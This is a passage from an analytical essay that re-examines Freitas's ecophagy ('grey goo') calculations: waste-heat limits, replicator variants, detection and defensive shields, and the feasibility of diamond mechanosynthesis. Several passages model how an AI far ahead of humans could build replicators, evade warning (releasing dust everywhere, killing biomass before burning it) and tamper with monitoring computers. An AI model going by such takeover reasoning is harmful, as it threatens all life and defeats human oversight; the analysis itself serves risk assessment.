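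Plants would keep growing while replicators consumed the biosphere. Destroying vegetation would raise carbon dioxide levels in the air, which might make the surviving plants grow faster, although the experiments Freitas cited gave conflicting results. He estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year to outpace regrowth.

Freitas calculated the lower figure by counting the carbon that land and sea were already absorbing each year as new living matter. He included about 2 billion tonnes of carbon absorbed by the oceans, but most of that dissolves in the water and very little can become living matter. All marine life contains only about 6 billion tonnes of carbon, so it would double in three years if it took up everything the oceans absorbed. Without the ocean carbon, the lower figure falls to less than 0.3%.

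The upper figure is roughly everything that plants and other photosynthetic organisms add in a year. Most of this growth replaces material that dies or that animals and microbes eat. Replicators could therefore deplete the biosphere while taking much less than 10% a year, unless they displaced the other consumers.

Even at 10% a year, consuming the whole biosphere would take about ten years. Regrowth could not save it from replicators that consumed it in hours, days or even months. Regrowth would matter only if something else slowed them to many years, such as the need to keep their waste heat too low to notice.

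## Waste heat as the limit on speed

Freitas found ways around most of the limits he identified. An attacker could release replicators from more places, and a designer might be able to leave out the sulphur. Heat is harder to avoid. Replicators give off heat as they turn living matter into machines, and the faster they work, the hotter their surroundings get. At 100°C the water in their feedstock would boil, and at about 230°C wood could catch fire. Someone might notice the planet warming long before temperatures got that high.

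The waste-heat limit is the highest rate of conversion that keeps the Earth's surface below a chosen temperature. Freitas had already used a similar idea in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), a book on medical nanomachines. He estimated that all the active nanomachines on Earth could give off about 10¹⁵ watts before they seriously disturbed the climate. That is about 50 times what people use now, and it would allow each of ten billion people about ten kilograms of working machines. In the paper on ecophagy, he asked how fast replicators could consume the biosphere if they disturbed the climate much more.

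### The heat balance

When the Earth's surface is at a steady temperature, it loses energy as fast as it gains it. Freitas assumed that it gains energy from sunlight and the machines, and loses it only by radiation:

P_sun + P_machines = 4πR²εσT⁴

P_sun is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which Freitas put at 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, and P_machines is the heat from the replicators. R is the Earth's radius, 6.37 × 10⁶ metres, so 4πR² is its surface area. T is the average surface temperature in kelvin. The Stefan–Boltzmann constant, σ, is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. The emissivity, ε, measures how well the surface radiates heat compared with a perfect radiator, and he set it at 0.97, the value for soot.

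He then rearranged the equation to find the shortest time in which the replicators could complete their last doubling:

t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷)

t is in seconds, and E is the heat, in joules, that the replicators release during that doubling. The denominator is the number of watts the machines can add without heating the surface above temperature T.

With no machines, the balance gives a surface temperature of 281 K, or 8°C. Freitas's main case allows 4°C of warming, which he thought was roughly the smallest rise that climatologists would notice immediately. At 285 K, the machines can release 9.7 × 10¹⁵ watts of heat, nearly 500 times the power people use now. Freitas assumed that they release 100 megajoules per kilogram, so 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of biomass would yield 5 × 10²³ joules of heat. Releasing that much heat at the permitted rate takes about 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 20 months.

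He repeated the calculation for other temperatures and for machines that waste less energy. The table gives some of his results in everyday units.

| Surface temperature | 0.1 MJ/kg | 1 MJ/kg | 10 MJ/kg | 100 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12°C) | 14 hours | 6 days | 2 months | 20 months |
| 300 K (27°C) | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | 4 months |
| 320 K (47°C) | 1 hour | 11 hours | 5 days | 6½ weeks |
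| 373 K (100°C) | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 500 K (227°C) | 5 minutes | 50 minutes | 8 hours | 3½ days |

The time is proportional to the heat released per kilogram. At the boiling point of water, it falls from about a million seconds at 100 megajoules per kilogram to about a thousand seconds at 0.1. The temperature limit matters most near the top of the table. Sunlight alone keeps the surface at 281 K, so a limit of 285 K lets the machines add very little heat. Raising the limit to 300 K lets them work five times as fast.

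### From doubling to a constant rate

Replicators that doubled every couple of minutes would reach the heat limit after consuming almost none of the biomass. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, a kilogram of machines that builds another kilogram in 100 seconds gives off a megawatt. Freitas considered a case where the surface is allowed to warm to 300 K, so the machines could release about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts. They would produce that much heat when they weighed 5 × 10¹⁰ kilograms, or 0.001% of the biomass. By his growth formula, a single replicator would have descendants weighing that much in total after about an hour and fifty minutes.

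After that, the machines could add only about half a million tonnes to their mass each second, however many of them there were. Each doubling would take twice as long as the one before. Freitas calculated that about 17 doublings would remain and that the last would take 10⁷ seconds. The earlier ones combined would take about as long, for a total of roughly seven months.

### Checking the 20 months

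Freitas's estimate of 20 months depends on a mistake about mass. Drexler's 100 megajoules is the heat from making a kilogram of finished product, but Freitas multiplied it by the mass of the whole biosphere. He estimated that the replicators' final mass could be at most 23% of that, or 1.15 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Building that mass of machines would release 1.15 × 10²³ joules. With 4°C of warming, building them would take a little over four months, including about two for the last doubling. Freitas did not publish these shorter times, which come from putting his figure for the mass of the machines into his equation.

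The estimate of seven months for a surface at 300 K also counts some of the heat twice. Freitas described E as the heat from converting the remaining half of the biomass, but he calculated it from all the biomass. His 10⁷ seconds therefore already covers every doubling, and he should not have multiplied it by two to include the earlier ones. With both mistakes corrected, the replicators would need less than four weeks and would reach the heat limit with about 14 doublings left.

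The biosphere also holds less than 5 × 10²³ joules, about 10²³ by Freitas's figure and 2 × 10²² by the newer ones. Replicators that ran only on biomass could not release more heat than that, however wasteful they were. The next table applies Freitas's equation to each of these amounts of heat. Only the first row is his own result.

| Source of the heat | Total heat (joules) | Time at 4°C of warming |
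|---|---|---|
| 100 MJ/kg for the whole mass of the biosphere | 5 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 100 MJ/kg for machines containing 23% of that mass | 1.15 × 10²³ | just over 4 months |
| All the chemical energy in the biosphere, by Freitas's figure | 10²³ | just under 4 months |
| 100 MJ/kg for machines with the mass of carbon in the 2018 census | 5.5 × 10²² | 2 months |
| All the chemical energy in the biosphere, by newer estimates | 2 × 10²² | 3½ weeks |

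The last row gives the best estimate of the longest delay that a 4°C limit could impose on replicators with no other fuel. Replicators that wasted less energy would finish sooner, and those that wasted more would destroy the biosphere but run out of fuel before using all the carbon.

Replicators might also use sunlight, which would warm the planet much less than getting the same energy by burning biomass. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, point out that most of the light a solar collector absorbs would have warmed the surface anyway. The extra heat comes from light that the surface would otherwise have reflected. By their formula, a perfectly black collector on a planet that reflects 30% of its sunlight adds 0.3 watts of heat for each watt it absorbs.

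### Reflection and the greenhouse effect

Freitas's balance leaves out the sunlight the Earth reflects and the heat greenhouse gases trap. These omissions partly cancel, so the Earth he calculates without machines is only 7°C colder than the real one. He suggested that a more realistic emissivity of 0.69 would lengthen the last doubling by about 40%, but this is true only at very high temperatures, where sunlight hardly matters. With that emissivity and no reflection, his equation gives a surface temperature of 33°C before any machines are running.

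Balbi and Lingam studied the waste heat of industrial civilisations, using a balance that includes both effects. It gives the warming as a fraction of the original temperature:

ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

ΔT is the warming and T₀ is the temperature without the machines. Q is the machines' heat per square metre, A is the fraction of sunlight the planet reflects, and S is the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere, about 1,370 watts per square metre. The strength of the greenhouse effect cancels out. For 4°C of warming on the real Earth, the formula gives about 14 watts per square metre, against 19 in Freitas's balance. The times at 4°C should therefore be about 40% longer, so the three and a half weeks in the last row become nearly five.

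They could be longer still, because the formula may understate the warming. When Balbi and Lingam applied it to the heat that industrial regions might give off in 2100, they got 0.36°C of warming, while climate simulations had given 0.44 to 0.54°C.

### Heat on the ground

Both balances assume that the surface has had time to reach its new temperature, but the air and oceans would absorb a lot of heat first. By Freitas's figures, warming the whole atmosphere by one degree takes about 5 × 10²¹ joules. If the biosphere holds 2 × 10²² joules, burning all of it would warm the air by about 4°C, even if no heat escaped to space or into the sea. The biomass would therefore run out before the world's air reached 100°C.

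Freitas knew that his 10²³ joules of heat would warm the sea and the land by only about 0.01°C if spread through both. But he argued that the heat would build up where the replicators were working, because wood and still air conduct it poorly. If all of it stayed in the biomass and the machines, they would warm by about 5,000°C. He also considered a centimetre of still air over the foliage. If the replicators consumed everything in 10,000 seconds, one side of that layer would have to be about 7,000°C hotter than the other, which would set the air moving. If they took six months, the difference would be about 4°C, which he thought satellites could detect.

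The biomass on an average square metre of land holds 110 megajoules. If replicators released that energy over the two hours that their copying speed allows, the square metre would give off more than 14 kilowatts. By Freitas's balance, the ground would reach about 450°C, and the feedstock would burn before they could build with it. If they took a day, the ground would reach about 140°C, and if they took a month, it would warm by about 8°C. These figures ignore wind, which would carry away some of the heat, and a rainforest would get much hotter than the average.

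A conversion that took a year would add only about 3.5 watts per square metre of land and warm it by less than 1°C. Balbi and Lingam put the present warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have added at 2.7 watts per square metre. Heat alone might not reveal replicators working this slowly, though people would notice the forests disappearing.

### Heat per kilogram

These land temperatures assume that the replicators release all the energy in the biomass as heat. Replicators that stored most of that energy in their own structure could work much faster at the same temperature. Nobody has measured how much heat such a replicator would release, and estimates vary enormously.

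Drexler thought that his figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram might fall to 0.1 if nearly every step could run backwards almost as easily as forwards, losing very little energy. In *Nanomedicine*, Freitas reports an example between these figures, in which machinery making diamond-like parts from hydrocarbons might waste 3 megajoules per kilogram and joining the parts into larger structures would probably take about 13 more. The reaction that makes the parts also releases about 15 megajoules per kilogram, of which about 12 would be left after running the machinery. The machines would have to use or store that energy, or give it off as heat.

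At the other extreme, Freitas and Merkle calculated that a molecular assembler they had designed would need 3,800 to 15,000 megajoules to build a kilogram of copies. If it ran on biomass, it would have to burn more than a hundred kilograms of carbon for each kilogram it built.

Finney thought 100 megajoules per kilogram was the wrong choice. A replicator trying to avoid detection would need to stay cool, so its designer would prioritize low waste. Finney also found it odd that advanced nanomachines should do worse than plants, which Freitas had put at 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. He pointed out that at 10 megajoules per kilogram, Freitas's seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

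The figure for plants is misleading, however, because it appears to be the energy they store, not the energy they waste. It is close to the 35 megajoules that Schramski and colleagues found in each kilogram of biomass carbon. Freitas based it on a total of 1.4 × 10¹⁴ watts for the world's plants, which he had calculated in *Nanomedicine* from the energy needed to fix carbon dioxide.

Bacteria are a better comparison. Freitas and Merkle estimated that *E. coli* growing on glucose uses 48 megajoules for each kilogram of new cells, but that includes the energy stored in the cells. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012) uses measurements of the heat that *E. coli* gives off when it grows as fast as it can in a rich broth, which works out at about 5 megajoules per kilogram of dry cell. The broth contains ready-made pieces of protein, which replicators eating wood would not have.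 Even so, a real replicator that copies itself in 20 minutes can release only a twentieth of the heat that Freitas assumed. Machines that released as little heat per kilogram could consume the plants on an average square metre of land in a week and warm the land by about 5°C.

Robert Bradbury, who had reviewed drafts of Freitas's paper, defended the higher figure in a reply to Finney, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000). He argued that early nanomachines would be less efficient than living things, which have had billions of years to improve. He also thought that efficient machines would be slow. Cells mostly let molecules drift to where they are needed, which takes time but produces little heat, and a machine that moved them faster would waste more energy. He knew of no evidence that a replicator could be both fast and efficient.

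Bradbury's trade-off would make rapid copying difficult, but it matters less once heat has slowed the replicators down. By then, a doubling that used to take minutes takes weeks or months, so they can do each step slowly. Replicators could copy themselves wastefully at first and switch to a more efficient method later, but no one knows how to build machines that can do both.

England argued that physics sets a minimum for the heat a replicator gives off. The minimum is higher if the replicator copies itself quickly and its copies last a long time, because the process is then harder to reverse. In his preprint, *E. coli* produced less than three times the minimum. According to MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow*, the published version put the figure at no more than about six times. If England is right, replicators as quick and durable as bacteria would always release a noticeable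 amount of heat.

But *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (Kolchinsky, 2024) argues that there is no such general minimum. England's bound depends on how often a new cell turns back into exactly the food it came from. Dead cells break down into other things, at a rate that has no fixed connection with the heat of copying. When Kolchinsky put the observed death rate of *E. coli* into the bound, the minimum for a whole bacterium was less than the energy a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP, its usual fuel. The real cell produces about 50 billion times more. If he is right, the waste-heat limit depends on how well a replicator can be designed, and physics does not guarantee that a good one would produce much heat.

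### How much warning heat would give

The 20-month scenario also assumes that the replicators are trying to hide by keeping warming to no more than four degrees. Finney thought this was absurd, because people would notice the biosphere disappearing long before they checked the average temperature. Bradbury agreed that the scenario made little sense as a prediction and said the paper was only meant to set limits.

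An attacker who didn't care about being noticed could leave much less time to respond. In a second message, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, Finney (2000) imagined someone spreading billions of dormant replicators around the world as dust. They would all start copying at once and slow down only when the surface reached boiling point. Finney calculated that going from 4°C of warming to 100°C would take six or seven doublings. Freitas's equation gives about five, which would take less than ten minutes at 100 seconds each.

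The replicators' heat output could rise that quickly, but the temperature of the whole planet could not, and biomass alone could not raise it that far. At the rate Freitas's balance allows for a surface at 100°C, the replicators would give off about 2.5 kilowatts per square metre of land and use up the average patch of vegetation in about half a day. If satellites could detect a single extra watt per square metre everywhere on land, they would detect the replicators about 11 doublings before the output reached 2.5 kilowatts, which is less than 20 minutes of warning. Freitas was right that fast replicators would be hot and therefore easy to see, but his months of warning apply only to replicators that limit their heat output.

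Killing the biosphere also releases much less heat than turning it into machines. Peter McCluskey suggested in *Re: poly: New paper on Grey Goo problem* (McCluskey, 2000) that a replicator could convert a tenth of the living matter around it and keep the rest in a "stomach" for later. It would release roughly a tenth of the heat, so destruction could spread about ten times as fast as Freitas's limit allows. McCluskey saw no reason to think this was the most dangerous strategy, and argued that the limit should be recalculated from the least energy needed to kill a given mass of living things, including the energy needed to build the machines that did it. An AI that wanted the biomass as fuel could kill everything first and burn it slowly afterwards.

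## Replicators grown in air, sea or rock, and the proposed defences

Replicators that burn living matter heat their surroundings. Freitas also considered three kinds that would grow on something else and harm living things afterwards or as a side effect. He called them grey plankton, grey dust and grey lichens, and they would grow in the sea, in the air and on rock respectively.

### Plankton on the seabed

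Grey plankton would live on the sea floor and feed on the methane trapped there and the carbon dioxide dissolved in the water. Each of these stocks holds tens of times as much carbon as all living things. Once the population was large enough, it would move onto land and consume the life there.

Energy limits these replicators, because methane needs oxygen to burn. Methane can also react with carbon dioxide to leave pure carbon and water, but Freitas calculated that this releases only 0.5 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. At his usual figure of 100 megajoules to build a kilogram of machinery, the replicators would have to process 200 kilograms of carbon to build one kilogram of themselves. Bringing oxygen down from the surface would give them far more energy but require more complicated machines.

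Freitas expected heat to reveal grey plankton early. He assumed that instruments would detect it if the water near the sea floor warmed by 1°C over a depth of 100 metres. Using the thermal conductivity of still water, he calculated that machines releasing 0.005 watts per square metre would cause this warming. About 20,000 tonnes of replicators spread over the whole seabed would release that much heat if they copied themselves every 1,000 seconds. By then, they would have used about a billionth of the carbon available to them.

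But moving water carries heat away in the deep sea, so the replicators would have to become much more numerous before thermometers could detect them, unless they were crowded into one place. Heat from the Earth's interior already rises at about 0.05 watts per square metre, ten times Freitas's threshold. By his reasoning, it should make the bottom of the sea about 10°C warmer than the water 100 metres above, but it doesn't. Detecting the replicators once they had used a billionth of the carbon would also leave little time to respond. At that replication time, exponential growth would multiply the population a billionfold in less than six hours, if the machines could get enough energy.

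Sampling the sea floor looks more promising. Replicators totalling 20,000 tonnes would number about 20 million per square metre of seabed. In the lowest millimetre of water, they would be roughly as common as natural cells of the same size. Samplers would still have to distinguish them from bacteria, viruses and specks of debris. If the replicators drifted upwards, natural cells would vastly outnumber them.

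### Dust in the air

Grey dust would float in the atmosphere, run on sunlight and build itself from air. It would block the light that plants need, much as Drexler's artificial "plants" would on the ground, but it would not eat anything alive. Of the paper's scenarios, this is the closest to the one Yudkowsky later described for AI, in which the machines also use sunlight and take their material from the air.

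Grey dust would have to be made almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, because the silicon and sulphur in most of Drexler's designs are extremely scarce in air. Replicators of this kind are hard to build. Freitas checked three parts, and the one that came closest to this composition was 91% those four elements.

Freitas estimated how long a machine with a radius of one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) would take to replicate. He calculated that it would need about 12,300 seconds to collect enough carbon dioxide and 11,000 to 53,000 seconds to collect enough sunlight, and he concluded that carbon was the main limit. His carbon dioxide figure is a thousand times too high, since his formula and constants give 12.3 seconds. Carbon dioxide is a small part of the air, but its molecules hit such a tiny machine very often, so the speed of copying depends on sunlight. Carbon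 dioxide limits only the total amount of dust.

This mistake doesn't affect his estimate of how quickly the sky would darken, because he based that on sunlight. Smaller machines would copy themselves faster, but ultraviolet light would damage them sooner. He settled on a radius of 275 nanometres and a replication time of 2,750 seconds, and calculated the time to darken the sky as:

t = τ × ln(4fR²/r²)

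Here r is the radius of one machine, R is the radius of the Earth, and f is the opacity. Opacity reaches 100% when the machines' combined cross-section equals the area of the Earth's surface. Starting from a single machine, the dust would reach 1% opacity in 1.85 days and 100% in two days. Freitas took 1% as the smallest dimming that instruments would reliably detect, which leaves about 3.5 hours of warning. The warning lasts 4.6 replication times for any replicator that grows this way.

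Full opacity would take about 370 million tonnes of dust, containing less than a two-thousandth of the carbon in the air. About 37% of the light from directly overhead would still get through, because randomly scattered particles overlap. The machines would then shade one another and could no longer grow exponentially, but they would add another 370 million tonnes every 46 minutes. The sky would be nearly black within a few hours. Freitas calculated that the machines would take another 72 days to use up the carbon dioxide.

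The two-day figure assumes very good conditions. It depends on a replication time of 2,750 seconds, which requires more than 500 watts of sunlight per square metre, day and night. Freitas's range for noon on a clear day was 100 to 400. At the Earth's average surface sunlight of 176 watts per square metre, replication would take about 8,300 seconds. The dust would then need six days to reach full opacity, and there would be nearly 11 hours of warning. Both the two-day and six-day figures exclude the time the dust needs to spread, which would be most of a month from one release site.

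Particle counters might detect the dust sooner. In 2000, computer chip factories already measured as few as about ten particles per cubic metre, while at full opacity there would be about 500 million replicators per cubic metre. Freitas suggested that better monitors might detect a hundred-millionth of that concentration, which would extend the warning from 3.5 hours to about 14. The monitors would have to distinguish a few replicators from the 20 million or so ordinary dust particles in each cubic metre of country air.

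### Lichens on rock

Grey lichens are hypothetical replicators that would etch rock, as real lichens slowly do, to obtain silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen. They would build themselves with almost no carbon. They would have plenty of material but would depend on sunlight for energy, since most rock cannot burn.

Freitas supposed that the replicators covered all the land and captured 30% of strong sunlight, at 400 watts per square metre, for eight hours a day. They could then build about 60,000 tonnes of machinery a second. In 2.6 years they would equal the mass of the biosphere, having converted about the top centimetre of the continents. With the newer, lower estimates of biomass, they would need about 14 months.

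The 2.6 years is a poor guide to how long people would have to respond, because machines that collected sunlight over all the land would shade plants from the start. A layer one micrometre thick might be enough to do this, and it would weigh less than a ten-thousandth of Freitas's figure for the biosphere. He recognised this danger with grey dust, which could settle on the ground and keep copying itself there, starving plants of light under a clear sky. He thought people would soon notice a fine dust on everything, and that soil samples would reveal grey lichens because they would look different from both rock grains and microbes.

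### Detection and clean-up

Freitas believed that prepared defenders could detect all three kinds early and defeat them. He recommended that satellites watch the whole surface of the Earth in infrared to track living matter and find sudden hot spots. Infrared monitoring suits replicators that burn biomass, but it would be less useful against dust and lichens, because most of the sunlight they used would have become heat anyway.

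He therefore also wanted nanomachines to take samples on land, at sea and in the air. In one example, 10²¹ of them would examine every non-bacterial cell on Earth about once a year. Together they would occupy only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts. If a milligram of replicators infested a large redwood, the monitors would find the first one in about a tenth of a second.

Ideally, the machines that fought the replicators would not be able to copy themselves. Freitas gave a condition for holding a population of replicators steady:

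M_defenders ≥ (t_destroy / τ) × M_replicators

Each M is a total mass, and t_destroy is the time a defender needs to find and disable one replicator. If that takes ten seconds and the replication time is 1,000 seconds, the defenders need 1% of the replicators' mass. The defenders cannot multiply, so there have to be enough of them at the start. If the replicators grow beyond 100 times the defenders' mass, the defenders can slow them down but cannot stop them without reinforcements.

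To clear grey dust from the air, Freitas proposed a mesh of carbon fibres, each a nanometre thick. People would launch 88 kilograms of defensive machines carrying pieces of the mesh from each of a million sites, about one per town. The machines would spread it over the whole planet and sink through the atmosphere in about 24 hours. If the defenders had only 3.5 hours of warning, the sky would darken long before the machines finished. Freitas argued that the dust would no longer be growing exponentially, so the defenders could catch up. He also suggested that 10,000 times as much mesh, some 44 million tonnes made in advance, could filter the atmosphere in about 15 minutes.

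The defenders would have to destroy every replicator, because a single survivor could start the process again. Freitas estimated that at 1% opacity, each person's lungs would contain about 10,000 replicators and the world's insects would contain 10¹⁶. He wanted the defensive machines to inspect or quarantine insects and birds before letting them through the net.

### A moratorium and research

Freitas also called for an immediate international moratorium on experiments with autonomous foraging replicators, which find their own material and energy. He exempted living organisms, which guidelines already covered, and software simulations, which he considered essential preparation. He proposed a long-term research programme to study possible attacks, develop ways to distinguish friendly machines from hostile ones, and eventually design the defences.

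Freitas and Merkle later argued for national and international bans on any replicator that was not inherently safe. One safe design would depend on instructions broadcast from outside and could not copy itself without them. They also described an attempt to get the US government to study the danger. In 2003, the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring a review of safe nanotechnology, covering self-replicating machines, defences and the use of nanotechnology to develop AI. The final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was technically feasible.

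### Joy's objection to a shield

Bill Joy thought a defensive shield could be as dangerous as the replicators. In an essay in Wired (2000), he criticised Drexler's proposal for a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of active nanomachines. Joy argued that nothing could prevent it from developing an autoimmune disorder and attacking the biosphere. He also doubted that anyone could build such shields in time, and concluded that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies. Later that year, responding to Freitas, he called a shield against ecophagy "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it".

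Freitas and Merkle replied that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly delay responsible groups working on defence. Offensive machines would then "achieve their intended objective" because nothing would stop them. This is a good reason to want a shield, but it does not show that one would be safe.

Freitas's preference for defenders that cannot copy themselves is a better answer to Joy, because a faulty defender could not multiply. But his monitoring plan would still put machines inside the cells of every plant and animal, and anyone who took control of them could do enormous harm. By late 2003, Joy had moved closer to Freitas and Merkle's position and wanted to "give the good guys a head start".

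Freitas became slightly more cautious too. He and Merkle had written that emergency services for nanotechnology accidents would be as effective as those for fires. When he restated the argument in *Molecular Manufacturing* (2006), he wrote only that they "may be" as effective. He added that the biosphere needs time to adapt to new replicators, as invasive species show.

### When the defenders are not equal

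Freitas's confidence in defence depends on the defenders having technology as good as the attackers' and preparing in advance. If both conditions hold, the defenders can build a large force beforehand and concentrate on fighting, while the replicators must also copy themselves. Destroying a complex machine takes fewer resources than building one. Freitas found that defence becomes harder once the replicators have finished multiplying, and that preparation is then the only one of these advantages that remains fully effective.

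An even stricter proposal on the trade website Nanotechnology Now calls for defenders to be in place beforehand, on the grounds that rogue machines would spread too fast for anyone to bring defenders to the scene.

An AI far ahead of humans could make both of Freitas's conditions fail. If it built the first replicators, nobody else would have nanomachines to use against them, and people might see the disaster by satellite but be unable to stop it. Preparation would also be difficult, because people might not know which materials or places to monitor, and the AI might tamper with the computers that ran the monitoring system. A moratorium could keep laboratories from building replicators that an AI could steal or copy, but it would not stop an AI that could make its own.

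Glenn Reynolds, a defender of nanotechnology and a board member of the Foresight Institute, conceded in his reply to Joy that dangerous technologies "may enjoy an advantage" over defences in the early days. People might overcome that advantage with help from AIs about as capable as the hostile one, but those AIs would have to build the defences before an attack began, and people would have to trust them with machines powerful enough to police the biosphere.

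Even with better technology, an AI would be limited to the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and could build grey dust only from the carbon in the air. Replicators that burned biomass would still give off heat. But much of the warning time Freitas calculated depends on his engineering assumptions. He assumes that grey dust uses only 5% of the light that falls on it and needs 100 megajoules to build each kilogram, while the minimum for making diamond from carbon dioxide is about 33 megajoules per kilogram.

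A machine of the same size that wasted nothing could copy itself in a little over two minutes in average sunlight. That would leave about ten minutes of warning between 1% and full opacity. No real machine is likely to be that efficient, but an AI's design might get much closer to the limit than Freitas's does. The AI would have less control over the wind, so it would still have to release the dust from many places to darken the whole sky within days.

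## Whether such machines can be built

Freitas calculated what replicators could do to the Earth, but nobody has built one. An AI could use them this way only if diamond-like replicators are physically possible, if they can work outdoors without a supply of clean ingredients, and if the AI can develop them before people stop it. Evidence about one of these conditions often doesn't settle the others. For example, a machine that copies itself only in a vacuum chamber might be excellent for manufacturing but unable to turn a forest into more copies of itself.

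### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler proposed in 1981 that a machine could build things by holding each reactive molecule against the exact spot where it should bond, a method called mechanosynthesis. According to the Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*, he introduced the word "assembler" in 1986 for devices able to "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern". He published a detailed technical analysis, *Nanosystems*, in 1992.

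Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, Smalley asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and said the simple answer was "never". Finney copied the main argument to a mailing list and said it would offer little new to people who already knew Smalley's criticisms.

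The bond between two atoms depends on all the other atoms nearby. Smalley argued that a machine inserting one atom would therefore have to control the neighbouring atoms too, and he supposed that each would need its own arm. The arms would not all fit into the space available, which is about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) across, because they are made of atoms themselves and can't be thinner than an atom. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the arm carrying it, so the arm would often be unable to release it in the right place.

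Drexler replied in 2003 with an open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News printed with three later letters as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). He called the fingers a straw man, because he had always proposed moving reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to one another without fingers to hold them. This answers the fat fingers problem well but the sticky fingers problem less well, because a tool that holds a molecule still has to release it.

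Smalley then turned to enzymes, the proteins that guide chemical reactions in cells. He agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he asked where a machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect when one needed replacing. He also argued that enzymes work only in water, so a machine using them could never make steel or a crystal of silicon. A machine that worked without water, he said, would need a kind of chemistry that had eluded scientists for centuries.

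Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring the molecules together under computer control, and spare parts would take over when others failed. Groups of atoms fixed beside the reaction site could imitate the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. Keeping the molecules apart until they were due to react would prevent most unwanted reactions. He claimed that well-chosen reactions could run a million times a second, about as reliably as switching operations in a computer.

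In the last letter, Smalley conceded that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but he thought they would usually react in the wrong way. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

A replicator needs only the reactions that build its own parts, so being limited to a short list of reactions would not make assemblers impossible, although Smalley still concluded that they were. The assembler that Freitas and Merkle designed would contain about 204 million atoms, all but 60 of them carbon or hydrogen. A few kinds of reaction might be enough for such a machine, provided they almost never went wrong.

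His claim about water was also too strong. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), which includes the study of molecular self-assembly that Congress requested in 2003, cites enzymes that work at temperatures and pressures outside the normal range for life. It also notes that the protein complex that makes oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in ordinary watery surroundings. These examples support Drexler only a little, because neither is much like a dry machine working in a vacuum.

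### One error in 100 million

The committee was more concerned about reliability. The more parts a machine has to put together, the more likely it is that something will go wrong. If a machine makes N placements and each goes wrong with probability p, the chance of a perfect result is:

(1 − p)^N

Freitas's smallest replicator has 70 million atoms. To make a perfect copy half the time, it could misplace only about one atom in 100 million. Designers could relax this requirement by adding spare parts or by checking each part before using it, and cells and factories do something similar. A population of replicators could also grow even if some copies were faulty. The error rate would still have to be extremely low.

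The committee thought that to make large objects, molecular machinery would also have to run very fast and waste almost no energy. It acknowledged that Drexler and others had given technical reasons to expect all of this. But in its conclusion, which the Foresight Institute has reproduced, the committee found that the reliability of such systems was very hard to predict and that there seemed to be no experiments to support the predictions, and it recommended doing some.

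### Ten months with diamond

Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration, a small group that began in the early 2000s, had already started planning such machines. It intended to start with simple mechanosynthesis on diamond, go on to complex structures, and then run many tools in parallel. It hoped to finish those stages by 2023 and to have commercial, self-replicating nanofactories by 2030. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, investigated what became of the effort. Almost everyone in the collaboration worked on theory, and only one team did experiments.

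The theorists simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The tool is a small diamond-like cage that holds the pair with two germanium atoms. Lowering the pair onto the surface is easy, because carbon bonds readily to diamond. But the pair is then attached to both the surface and the tool, and lifting it off takes less energy than leaving it behind, a problem very close to Smalley's "sticky fingers". In the simulation, the germanium tool failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time.

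In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. The tools could also ruin one another if they touched, because two could fuse, or one could tear a hydrogen atom from the other and become useless. Keeping them apart would solve this in principle but would be awkward in a factory with billions of tools.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the experiments. He had written a sceptical critique of Drexler's ideas in 2004 and joined the project after corresponding with Freitas. The work began in 2008. After ten months his team had only a few blurred images of a diamond surface, and they needed sharp ones to tell whether an atom had gone to the right place.

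The trouble came from a detail the simulations had left out. An atomic force microscope scans a surface with a fine tip, and the image depends on the last few atoms of that tip. On silicon, researchers can restore a damaged tip by pressing it into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so Moriarty's team had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and move it back. The team eventually changed to silicon, where it used mechanical force to operate a tiny switch. titotal found hardly any work on diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013, although at least two private companies have reportedly pursued it since.

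Other materials have been easier to manipulate atom by atom. Researchers at IBM spelled out the company's initials with xenon atoms in 1990, and in 2003 another team moved selected silicon atoms across a silicon surface using only mechanical force. In 2004, scientists put single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in a silicon crystal, according to the National Research Council. But Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used a microscope tip to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure, and that marauding swarms of nanobots would not arrive anytime soon.

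These results show that diamond mechanosynthesis is much harder than its supporters expected, but not that it is impossible, since a single team gave up on a very difficult surface after less than a year. titotal thought the research was reasonable and might resume if someone found a better way to image diamond.

### A machine that feeds itself

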